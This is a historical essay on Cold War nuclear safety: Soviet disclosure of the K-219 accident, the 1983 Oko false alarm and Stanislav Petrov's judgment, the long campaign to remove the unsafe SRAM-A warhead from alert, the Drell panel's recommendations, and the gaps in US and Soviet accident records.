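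The presence of observers does not fully explain why Moscow announced the K-219 accident so quickly. Other countries were also bound to find out about Chernobyl, because its radioactive cloud crossed the Soviet border, yet Moscow still kept quiet at first. By October, Soviet leaders had seen how such a delay harmed them. Gorbachev was also about to meet Reagan in Iceland and had good reason to avoid a quarrel beforehand. The Politburo transcript supports a mixture of these motives. Gorbachev was pleased that Reagan had thanked him, and he passed on a remark, apparently from Raúl Castro, that people used to learn about such accidents from the American media. The transcript is not conclusive, because the leaders had already decided on the first announcement at an earlier meeting.

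Chernobyl is probably why the Soviet government disclosed the K-219 accident within a day. It could not have kept the accident secret anyway, because foreign aircraft could see the submarine. A serious accident that no foreigner could see would have been a better test of Soviet openness.

The announcements were also quick but less than frank. After the submarine sank, Gorbachev suggested saying that radioactivity might eventually spread at great depth. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted to add that it would not be dangerous. They considered a vaguer sentence about experts studying the consequences, and Gorbachev finally proposed saying there was no threat of contamination. Kudrik (2003), a Bellona writer, treats the discussion as an early exercise in public relations. However, Gromyko insisted on telling the Soviet public about the sinking, and Gorbachev wanted the news on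 radio and television that day.

Moscow had announced that the burning submarine carried ballistic missiles, while SAC had refused to admit that its missile in Arkansas carried a warhead. But people in Arkansas did not depend on SAC for information, because neighbours had seen the white smoke and reporters had watched the explosion. Senators could also demand an inquiry and vote for sirens. The Soviet public had only the government's account of the K-219 accident, and the crew's families had no legislature that could ask why the navy had sent the men to sea on an unfamiliar submarine.

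## The Soviet satellite false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer south of Moscow signaled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. A satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on his country's nuclear forces, thinks Moscow would not have fired whatever Petrov had said, although newspapers later called Petrov the man who saved the world.

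### How Oko looked for missiles

Oko, an old Russian word for "eye", was the first Soviet system of early-warning satellites. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in a long, narrow orbit, at altitudes from about 600 to 39,700 kilometres. It moved slowly near the top of this orbit and could watch the American missile fields for about six hours. Four satellites were enough for a continuous watch, but the full system had nine, so that several could usually see the same area.

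Each satellite had a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor that detected heat from missile exhaust. The satellites sent their data directly to Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow, where a computer determined whether a bright spot was a launch.

American satellites looked down at the Earth and had to pick out a missile against sunlit clouds and ground. Oko's satellites looked along the edge of the Earth instead, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, works out when this is possible. Imagine a line from the satellite to the missile that continues on the far side. The background is dark only if that line stays above the clouds, so the satellite must be low in the sky as seen from the missile. The highest permissible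 angle, α, is given by

cos α = (R + c) / (R + b),

where R is the Earth's radius, c the height of the highest clouds and b the height at which the missile's engines stop. With 6,378, 10 and 200 kilometres, the fraction is about 0.971 and α is about 14 degrees. If the satellite is any higher, its sensor sees sunlight reflected from whatever is behind the missile.

The usual explanation for this design is that Soviet engineers lacked sensors good enough to look straight down. Podvig thinks habit and cost mattered too. The Soviet Union had flown communications satellites in similar orbits since 1965, and it did not launch a satellite into geostationary orbit, where it would stay above one point on the Equator, until 1974.

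Oko was also unreliable. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed them in 1983. The military nevertheless put Oko on combat duty in 1982.

Soviet planners had wanted two kinds of sensor to confirm every warning. They built radars that could in theory detect American launches by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but these never worked well enough to be useful. Ordinary radars on Soviet territory could detect a missile only in the last 10 to 15 minutes of its flight, so Moscow had to rely on Oko alone for the first half of an attack.

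### Sunlight from the clouds

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) guess in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected from clouds caused the alarm. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite Cosmos 1382 could line up so that clouds above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reflected sunlight at the satellite like mirrors. The designers had expected the atmosphere to absorb much of the unwanted sunlight at such a shallow angle, but high clouds have little air above them. In this explanation, the computer counted another launch each time another cloud reflected the light.

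As support for this, Forden and his co-authors point out that in 1984 the Soviet Union began stationing a warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so the same reflection was unlikely to reach it and the other satellites at once. The timing is weak evidence, because the new satellite would probably have gone up without the false alarm. Podvig's 1994 article dates the approval of geostationary warning satellites to 1973.

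In his 2002 account, Podvig puts more weight on the software, which could not handle reflections. The two explanations are compatible, since the unusual light would not have caused a false alarm if the program had rejected it. The difference matters for safety because engineers can add a satellite to guard against one bad angle, but if the same faulty program processes every satellite's data, agreement between satellites is weak evidence of a launch. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found they matched the first warning. If so, this was another common-cause failure, and the matching readings would be hard to reconcile with the claim that Cosmos 1382 alone was at fault.

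### Petrov's shift

Petrov, 44, was a software engineer and deputy head of the department that worked on Oko's algorithms. He regularly took a 12-hour shift as duty officer to keep up with how the system behaved, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). That night he was standing in for a sick colleague.

A siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red on the wall. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. After the further launches appeared, the display changed to "MISSILE ATTACK" and Petrov's staff began to panic (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*). Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

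Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a war with five, all from the same base. He also doubted the alarm's reliability rating, because he believed the system could not technically reach its highest level of confidence in those conditions. He had spent weeks removing faults from the main computer and knew that the military had rushed the Oko satellite system into service. He had no confirmation from radar, and the images that operators could check by eye were inconclusive. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty.

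The lack of radar confirmation was one of his weaker reasons. In the first minutes it was almost no evidence of a false alarm, because real missiles would not have been in radar range yet either. NORAD's officers were in a much better position in November 1979, because they could check the false data on their screens against working satellites. In a study for the Cato Institute, Forden counts four serious false alerts in which satellites played a major part. The satellites reassured the leaders in three of them and caused the alarm only in 1983.

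The small number of missiles was a better argument, but an imperfect one, because Soviet leaders feared a strike aimed at them personally, which might have begun with a few weapons. Petrov's best reason was probably his knowledge of the computer. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer who sometimes talked with Petrov, thought his background mattered because he had not been trained to follow a checklist and accept a computer's output as final. Petrov was there by chance, as Arkhipov had been on B-59.

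Accounts differ on what Petrov did after concluding that the alarm was false. A newspaper account reproduced by the National Security Archive says he decided not to notify his superiors. Most other accounts say he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. Russia Matters adds that the computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues consider this possible because Petrov remembered officers there calling him to ask for more information. If so, Petrov could not have hidden the alert, and his contribution was to judge that it was false.

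Nearly all these details come from interviews he gave years later. His commander's memoirs confirm that the alarm happened, but, as with B-59, no published log or recording confirms the details.

### Would Moscow have fired?

*Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016) gives the familiar account that the alarm "nearly led to nuclear war" and Petrov's quick thinking prevented it. This account assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning.

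Podvig rejects that assumption. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. Petrov watched the data from one set of sensors. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him, and the political leaders were above them. Alarms were fairly common, and officers at these levels had procedures for checking them. Podvig is sure that one of these officers would have recognized this alarm as false.

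If all of them had believed the warning, the leaders could have issued a "preliminary command". This would have raised the readiness of the nuclear forces, made a launch physically possible (probably by releasing some of the locks), and authorized the military to retaliate if the attack proved real. The missiles would not have been launched until warheads had exploded on Soviet soil, so this false alarm would not have led to a launch.

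Podvig put the matter differently in 1994, when he wrote that Oko had given the Soviet Union the capability to launch on warning in 1982, and that this option had long been a significant part of both countries' strategies. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book he edited, describes the main Soviet option as a "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike", but says in the same passage that leaders would decide to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear strike on the country. Translation probably explains part of the discrepancy, because the Russian term for this kind of strike can also mean launching during an attack, after the first explosions.

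The evidence better supports his later view. Oko's planners deliberately designed it without the ability to detect submarine-launched missiles, which could have reached Moscow first. They also did not require it to detect isolated launches, because its purpose was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. A government that intended to launch on a satellite warning alone would have required a more capable system. The Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack in the 1980s, but that plan also required waiting for nuclear explosions before firing.

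Even so, Podvig describes what the procedures required, not how they would have worked if Petrov had endorsed the warning. Petrov told the BBC that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". He could not have known how the General Staff would react, but he knew how officers in his own headquarters treated a report from the system's experts. The command centres above him were also not fully independent checks, because they had the same satellite data and, for about the first 15 minutes, nothing to compare it with.

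Blair was much more alarmed than Podvig. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, and thought the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, agrees that thousands of warheads were on alert for use at short notice at the arsenal's peak, but disagrees with Blair about what would have triggered their use.

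If Petrov had confirmed the attack, an intermediate outcome seems more plausible than either a quick dismissal or a war. The General Staff might have persuaded the leaders to issue the preliminary command, and American intelligence might then have noticed Soviet forces preparing to launch without knowing why. Any real nuclear accident during those minutes would also have been far easier to mistake for the expected attack. Petrov's call kept the Soviet Union from reaching this stage, which was valuable even though it falls short of saving the world.

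### The war scare of 1983

Tense Soviet-American relations make it harder to be confident about how senior officers would have reacted. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had started Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Agents sent back inflated reports, which made Soviet leaders more anxious and led them to ask for more. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to build missile defences. Four days later Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, accused him of looking for ways to start and win a nuclear war, according to an article by the CIA. The United States was also about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

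On 1 September, less than four weeks before Petrov's shift, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. According to Chatham House, the airliner's track on Soviet radar had crossed that of an American reconnaissance aircraft, and controllers confused the two. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but no one on the ground reconsidered, and he received the order to fire.

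The case shows that Soviet officers could interpret ambiguous radar data in the most threatening way and then disregard a sign that they were wrong. It doesn't show that they would have done so with nuclear missiles, because a launch required the decision of the country's leader and shooting down an intruder did not. But that leader was Andropov, who had started RYAN and was by then gravely ill.

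In November NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some historians think it frightened Moscow more than Oko's false alarm did, because this time the warning signs came from real military activity. CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concludes that the Soviet fear of war was genuine. The other CIA article argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's reports more to help them strike the new American missile sites first than to help them retaliate. Podvig's argument does not address this danger, because a country that would never fire on a satellite warning might still attack if its spies had convinced it that war was coming. The Pershings had not arrived by September, however, so there were no new sites to attack on the night of the alarm.

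### Praise, then a reprimand

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defence forces, praised Petrov at first, and Petrov said he was promised a reward. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not written down events as they happened. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, his superiors reprimanded him over the paperwork and moved him to another post. He retired early and later had a nervous breakdown.

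Petrov thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He said in 2004 that if the military had decorated him, somebody would have had to take the blame for the alarm, above all the eminent scientists who had received billions to build the system. Scott Sagan described the same tendency to scapegoat in the American armed forces. Petrov's case is an extreme example because he made the right decision and the equipment was plainly at fault.

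A semi-official Russian history says that a serious false alarm led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and Oko's chief designer. It dates the episode to July 1983, which is either a mistake for September or a sign of another alarm that summer. Programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections. Senior officials therefore knew that the system was at fault, even though Petrov received the reprimand, and they corrected the system without pressure from a legislature or newspaper.

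Outsiders cannot tell whether they corrected everything they should have. There are also hints in Russian accounts that the Soviet Union had an accident with a training tape in the 1970s, similar to the one American officials described in 1979. Too little is public to say what happened or how far the warning travelled.

### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

Perimeter, the partly automatic system for retaliating if the country's leaders were killed, went on duty in early 1985, according to Hoffman. Soviet leaders could switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors would then check for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions. Planners had considered and rejected a version called the "Dead Hand", which would have operated without the officers in the bunker.

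Perimeter gave the leaders a reason to wait when a warning was doubtful, but in September 1983 they did not yet have it.

The two systems gave their operators different jobs. Oko's designers were proud that a computer rather than a person assessed the signals, so Petrov had to contradict the computer to do his job well. Perimeter's designers kept people at the last step because they did not trust sensors and computers to start a nuclear war on their own. But it is unclear how much those people could decide. They would have been cut off from everyone who could confirm what had happened, with permission already given and instruments indicating that the launch conditions had been met. The always/never problem therefore depended on the character of a few officers underground. An officer who distrusted his equipment as Petrov did would have prevented a sensor fault from causing a launch, but he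 would also have defeated the system's purpose in a real attack.

### Silence in Moscow

Leonid Brezhnev had complained to President Carter about NORAD's false alarm four years earlier, but the Soviet government said nothing about its own in 1983. There is no known record that it sent the coded message about unidentified objects provided for in the 1976 protocol.

Soviet officials could have argued that Petrov's quick judgment had removed the risk. Admitting the fault would also have revealed to Washington that Oko could mistake sunlight for missiles, which would have been useful to an enemy planning an attack. Military secrecy alone could explain the silence. The United States does not seem to have sent the message in 1979 either, and American officials had tried to play down their own alarms.

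American officials could not keep their own false alarms quiet for long, but the Soviet alarm stayed secret until Votintsev described it in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. NATO therefore went ahead with Able Archer six weeks after Petrov's shift without knowing that Soviet satellites had recently reported an American attack.

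## Outside pressure on American warhead safety, 1974–1990

In November 1974 Sandia formally warned the government that several American nuclear weapons might not be safe in a fire or a crash. One was the W69, the warhead of the SRAM-A short-range attack missile, which SAC's bombers carried on ground alert. The Air Force kept the missile on alert until June 1990. Engineers, official reviewers, senators and newspapers all took up the problem at different times, so the case helps to show what could make the military change a weapon already in service.

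### One in a million

In a March 1968 letter, two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that faulty components would detonate a warhead before anyone sent the signal to prepare it for use. The limits were one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal storage and handling, and one in a million for each warhead exposed to an accident such as a fire or crash. The House Armed Services Committee's Drell panel reprinted the letter.

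The older weapons did not meet these limits. In 1972 Sandia developed a system called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which improved on the single switch that had prevented a nuclear detonation at Goldsboro. A barrier surrounds the electrical parts that detonate the weapon, and power can enter only through two devices called strong links. One closes only after it receives coded information from the operator, and the other only after it senses motion that matches the weapon's intended flight.

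According to the Drell panel, tests and analysis showed that one strong link would fail in an accident less than once in 1,000 times. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which meets Walske's limit. The multiplication is more justified here than it was for the Goldsboro bombs, because the two links respond to different things. But an intense fire could still destroy both. The designers therefore added a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire hot enough to defeat the strong links should already have disabled the weapon. The designers could not keep one fire from reaching every part, so they controlled the order in which the parts would fail.

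Insensitive high explosive protects against a different danger, the scattering of plutonium. Conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact of roughly 1,200 to 1,300. But it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead must be larger and heavier or give a smaller yield. Some newer warheads also have a fire-resistant pit, a metal shell that should hold molten plutonium through several hours of burning aircraft fuel. The shell is little help if the explosive detonates, so it is useful mainly with insensitive explosive.

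The panel estimated that a detonation of the conventional explosive could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire alone.

### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He first proposed putting the new safety system into four types of bomb: the B28, B43, B57 and an early version of the B61.

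Stevens, who led much of Sandia's safety work, writes that the laboratory's senior managers were indifferent or openly opposed when they heard the plan in February 1974. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that it would make Sandia's earlier work look imperfect. They also thought new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and the money would be better spent on research. In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, who listened but did not act.

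Fowler then put the warning in writing in a letter to Graves dated 15 November. He asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over ten years, and to replace four others with models it already planned to build. Until then, Sandia wanted officials to tell the secretary of defense about the risk and to keep these weapons on alert only where national security "absolutely required" it.

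Sandia also had physical evidence from Stan Spray's group, which had burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave in an accident. Charring could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor. Solder that melted out of a fuse could flow back and reconnect the circuit. It was therefore unsafe to assume that a fire would disable the weapon.

Spray showed the damaged parts to visitors in what became known as the "burned-board briefing". Graves and Donald Cotter, who had succeeded Walske at the Pentagon, reacted so angrily that Stevens thought their comments "defied reason", though Stevens sided with Sandia in the dispute and was not a neutral witness. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon had insensitive explosive made mandatory for the B77 bomb, the only new weapon then in development.

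By 1990 Sandia had briefed about 5,000 people, many of them its own staff. The campaign greatly improved the safety of new designs but did much less for the weapons already on the bombers. The first bomb with the new electrical system entered service in 1977, and the first weapons with insensitive explosive followed in 1979.

### Why more study seemed enough

Officials responded to the Fowler letter by asking for detailed safety studies of each weapon, which Stevens saw mostly as a way to delay. But the officials had some reason to wait. No American weapon had ever detonated by accident, and SAC had stopped flying armed bombers on alert. Refitting old weapons would use money that the services wanted for new ones, which would be safer anyway. If the risk was as small as it seemed from the record, another year of study would add very little danger.

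The accident record could not show that American weapons met Walske's limit of one in a million. Eric Schlosser counts 23 weapons that had been directly in a fire by the late 1960s, none of which detonated. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the chance of failure is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 23 weapons, that is about 13%. Showing that the chance was below one in a million would have taken about three million fires without a detonation. The record was therefore consistent with a weapon that met Walske's limit and with one that was 100,000 times worse. Even this calculation is generous, because the fires and the weapons were not all alike.

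The weapons also stayed where they were while the problem was being studied. The Drell panel later said that in a dispute, a weapon should have to be proven safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger was not enough. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, Sandia instead had to prove that weapons were dangerous even though they had never detonated by accident.

### The missile on the alert bombers

The SRAM-A entered service in 1972, the same year Sandia developed its new safety system. Engineers worried in particular that a bomber might catch fire while its crew started the engines in a readiness drill, or that another aircraft might crash into a loaded bomber parked near the runway. SAC's crews also started their engines during real alerts, including those caused by the false alarms of June 1980, so an error in the warning system could increase the danger from the warheads.

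On 15 September 1980, three days before the Damascus accident began, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

Two reviews examined how the government managed warhead safety. In 1985, a presidential task group under Judge William Clark found it "distressing" that technical improvements identified in 1973 had not reached existing weapons until 1984. On its advice, Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council, with two members from the Defense Department and one from the Energy Department, to consider such problems. In 1988, a panel under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, told the Energy Department that "attention to safety has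 waned" and that the risk of an accident was unacceptably high. The council got a separate safety committee the following year, but the SRAM-A missile stayed on alert.

The National Security Archive's summary of Stevens's fuller account describes senior officials in both departments evading questions about the W69. The problem reached cabinet level partly by chance. When Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia in April 1989, Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour. Peurifoy later recalled that Glenn asked what the energy secretary, Admiral James Watkins, thought of the danger. Peurifoy replied that Watkins did not know about it, and Glenn promised to raise it with him. On 13 July Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney heard a briefing on weapons safety.

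Cheney and Watkins then reported in the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety Annual Report to The President* (1989) that the Energy Department could no longer verify that some weapons met the Pentagon's safety standards. Four types, the W69 and three versions of the B57 and B61 bombs, could respond unpredictably in certain accidents. The secretaries wanted to remove the SRAM-A, but said that no replacement was available and that there would not be enough of its successor, SRAM II, until the late 1990s. In the meantime, the Air Force had restricted some operations, and another study was under way.

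The two secretaries and the White House therefore had the main facts in writing, but the missile remained on the bombers. On 23 May 1990 the Washington Post reported the safety problems. The same day, the directors of all three weapons laboratories told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they wanted the missile off alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*. Al Narath, who had opposed the refit in 1974, was now Sandia's president. John Nuckolls of Livermore told reporters that the odds of an accident with the missile were much less than one in 100.

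Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers in June. By the end of the year he had permanently banned the Air Force from loading the missile on them in peacetime.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee sought its own advice from three physicists: Drell, of Stanford; John Foster, a former director of Livermore; and Charles Townes, of Berkeley, who had advised the government on strategic weapons. They knew the weapons programme well, but their review was external because they reported to Congress. The committee asked them to assess whether the safety standards were adequate, whether the weapons met them, and how the government could supervise safety better.

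In December 1990 the House Armed Services Committee's panel on nuclear weapons safety praised the professionalism of the armed services and noted that no accident had scattered plutonium since 1968. But it was concerned that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had gone unaddressed. Only about half of American weapons had the modern electrical system, and a quarter had insensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that earlier two-dimensional ones underestimated the risk of accidental detonation for some warheads.

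The panel's seven organizational recommendations dealt largely with who could raise a safety problem and whether that person would pay for it.

| Recommendation | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| "Red teams" to challenge the design and handling of each weapon | The service that used a weapon chaired the existing safety groups. |
| An independent advisory committee reporting to both secretaries | Members of the council's safety committee answered to the people who ran the weapons. |
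| More senior weapons offices in both departments | The Pentagon's official reported through three layers of management, and the Energy Department's post had no permanent holder for over three years. |
| The best-qualified person, civilian or military, in the Energy post that chaired the safety committee | The law required a serving officer, who might have to challenge higher-ranking colleagues. |
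| An Energy Department chairman for the Nuclear Weapons Council on safety matters | Two of the council's three members came from the Defense Department. |
| Training for new officials | Many had never seen a nuclear explosion and did not fully grasp its effects. |
| A joint policy directive, and a competition to design much safer warheads | Weapons below the 1968 standards had stayed in service for years. |

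The red teams were the most direct response to the events since 1974. Nobody developing a weapon could sit on the team that examined it. Peurifoy had depended on a senator's visit to escalate his concerns, but a red team could take any disagreement it could not settle with the designers to the council and, if necessary, to the two secretaries.

The panel also made four technical recommendations. It wanted modern electrical safety in every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every weapon carried by aircraft. It asked for an immediate review of missiles that lacked these features or had dangerous propellant close to their warheads. It said that designers should collect the data needed to analyse a new weapon's risks before starting work on it. It also wanted safety to become the first priority of weapons research, including work on designs that kept the plutonium apart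 from the explosive until someone armed the weapon. Such designs would have restored some of the protection lost when designers stopped using separate cores.

### The Trident warhead

The W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, was the hardest case. The missile carried up to eight of them in a ring around its third-stage motor. The warheads contained conventional explosive, and the motor used a propellant that could detonate. If the motor detonated while a crane was loading the missile into a submarine, fragments could strike several warheads from the side. The impacts might scatter plutonium or, in the worst case, produce a nuclear yield.

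The Navy had chosen this design in 1983 because it wanted maximum range with a full load of eight warheads. Using insensitive explosive would have meant a somewhat smaller yield, about 10% less range, or one fewer warhead. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced range by less than 4%. These losses were fairly modest, but the Navy believed that a submarine base was isolated enough to make the safety benefit insignificant. In 1978, the Senate Armed Services Committee had "strongly recommended" insensitive explosive for all future weapons but had not required it.

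The panel asked for a review comparing the risk with the cost of a new design, but it did not tell the government to cancel or redesign the missile. A shutdown at the Rocky Flats plutonium plant had interrupted production anyway, which left time for the review. The panel also pointed out a cheaper precaution. Crews could attach the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube, so that this kind of loading accident could not affect them.

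Cheney defended the W88 as safe "when properly and safely deployed". The Navy kept the warhead, which is still in service. A refurbishment programme that began production in 2021 replaced its ageing conventional explosive with new explosive of the same type, so it still lacks insensitive high explosive, the feature the panel considered most important for preventing plutonium dispersal.

The government acted on some of the other advice. The two departments issued a joint policy statement on weapons safety, security and control in 1991, and set up a joint advisory committee. It is less clear whether the red teams ever worked as the panel intended.

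### Safety and the test ban

Ray Kidder, a senior physicist at Livermore, was less worried than the panel. His *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written for the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in September 1990, called the weapons' nuclear safety record "perfect" because no accident had ever produced a nuclear yield. This is true, but the record includes the Goldsboro accident. Kidder still wrote that the stockpile "needs improvement", and he wanted the military to stop carrying nuclear weapons by air in peacetime and to keep armed bombers away from busy runways.

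These measures would remove much of the hazard without altering any warheads, which is the approach Nancy Leveson prefers. But they would work less well in a crisis. The Drell panel warned that the military would then take weapons like the SRAM-A out of storage and load them in a hurry, when accidents are more likely.

Kidder disagreed mainly about nuclear tests. *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, traces how the weapons laboratories' case against a comprehensive test ban changed. Until 1978, their main argument was that the Soviet Union might hide small explosions underground. After that, it was that untested warheads might become unreliable. In 1990, as the Cold War ended, their leading argument was safety. One could reasonably suspect from this sequence that the laboratories wanted to continue testing and had found a new justification.

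The suspicion is much more convincing for new warhead designs than for the SRAM-A. Sandia first complained about the old bombs in 1974, when safety was not the main argument for testing. Sandia's electrical improvements did not require nuclear tests, as Kidder pointed out. A warhead that kept its plutonium separate from its explosive would have required a great many. The Drell panel wanted vigorous research on such designs but did not discuss the effect on a test ban. Kidder doubted that the benefit would justify the damage to arms control.

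Kidder (1991) later estimated, in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, that 11 to 13 tests would be enough to bring the Minuteman III and both Trident warheads up to the best modern safety standard, or three to four for Minuteman alone. By his estimate, then, even making every proposed improvement to these missiles would not have required indefinite testing.

### What finally moved the missile

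Without the engineers' work, the senators and reporters would have had nothing to ask about. Insiders could also act quickly on their own when a remedy was easy. After finding in 1988 that some nuclear artillery shells were not reliably one-point safe, officials modified them so promptly that the Drell panel called the response exemplary. But removing the SRAM-A from SAC's daily alert meant giving up some readiness, and Sandia warned the military for sixteen years without persuading it to do so.

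Congress and the press probably determined when the missile came off alert. Cheney had known about the problem since at least July 1989 but did not act until about two weeks after the hearing and the Post's report. The effects of the hearing and the report are hard to separate because both came on the same day. They may have hastened a decision that was already close, since John Tuck, an Energy Department under secretary, said at the hearing that the missile would "probably" come off alert.

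The end of the Cold War made this decision much easier. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen in late 1989, and having a few fewer missiles on alert no longer seemed so dangerous. The warhead was no less safe in 1990 than in 1974. Officials had said they could not remove the SRAM-A until its successor, SRAM II, was ready, but Cheney removed it years before SRAM II was due. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the strategic bombers off alert and cancelled SRAM II. He also sped up the retirement of older weapons, which Kidder expected to leave only three missile warheads, including the W88, below modern safety standards.

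## What the accident records of the two countries can show

The United States has published a list of 32 nuclear weapon accidents, but the Soviet Union never published one. Most of what outsiders know about Soviet accidents comes from officers' memories, a few files that Russia released in the 1990s, and foreign governments that happened to observe the accidents.

### The Pentagon's list

The American list covers 1950 to 1980. According to *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, the Damascus explosion prompted the Pentagon to compile it. Researchers from the Defense and Energy departments took about two months, and the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprinted the result with critical comments. The researchers counted an unexpected event as an accident if a weapon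 burned, detonated, went missing or spread radioactivity, if someone launched one without authority and risked a war, or if there was a public hazard, "actual or implied". The list excludes NORAD's false alarms because they did not involve a weapon.

The official US count of accidents has changed with the definition and with what officials chose to release. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, report that the Pentagon listed 17 accidents in 1968 and 27 by 1977. The compilers of the final list dropped a 1963 fire in a Titan silo after finding that only a small rocket on the missile had fired. They also left out a 1966 event they classed as a "significant incident", in which a warhead came off a Navy missile and fell about eight feet. Maggelet and Oskins point out that the list omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the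 Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them.

The compilers believed their list was complete and thought it "possible but not likely" that they had missed an early accident. Eric Schlosser found one they had apparently missed, which happened in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an American air base in England. A fighter on alert dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire, and flames surrounded a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft until firefighters put them out. Schlosser says in Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that the American and British governments both denied the accident had happened. He also says that 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, for example because the bomb had no core. The full count therefore overstates how many accidents could have caused one.

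### The longer lists

In October 1967 the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency sent commanders a much longer secret list, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*. Schlosser, who obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, puts the total at about 1,000 events in ten years. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens of Sandia had never seen the list until Schlosser showed it to them, and they had not heard of many of the events.

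Many of the entries had little to do with nuclear danger. A forklift pushed 16 boxes of explosive parts off a trailer, and a dummy bomb landed on a tennis court when its parachute failed. Others were more worrying. In one, a crew unloading a training bomb pulled out its arming wires by mistake, and the bomb went through its normal firing sequence until it fired the wires in its detonators. The bomb was inert, but a crew could have made the same mistake with a live one. The agency had heard of very similar accidents three times.

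The secret list also gives details that the public one leaves out. The Pentagon's public summary of a bomber fire at an overseas base in January 1958 mentions slight contamination of a fire truck and one fireman's clothing. An entry in the secret list, apparently for the same accident, adds that bomb-disposal staff carried radioactive particles back to their home base on their shoes and clothes. The agency thought the amount harmless.

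The various American totals count different things.

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1950–1980 | Accidents under the Pentagon's definition |
| 16 | 1950–1980 | Listed accidents that Schlosser does not rule out as possible nuclear explosions |
| About 1,000 | 1957–1967 | Accidents and incidents, including those with training weapons |
| At least 1,200 | 1950–1968 | Weapons involved in incidents |

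The last figure comes from a study cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*. The figure is not a count of events, because one event could involve several weapons. Even the 1967 list does not give an exact number of events, because one of its entries covers three separate crashes.

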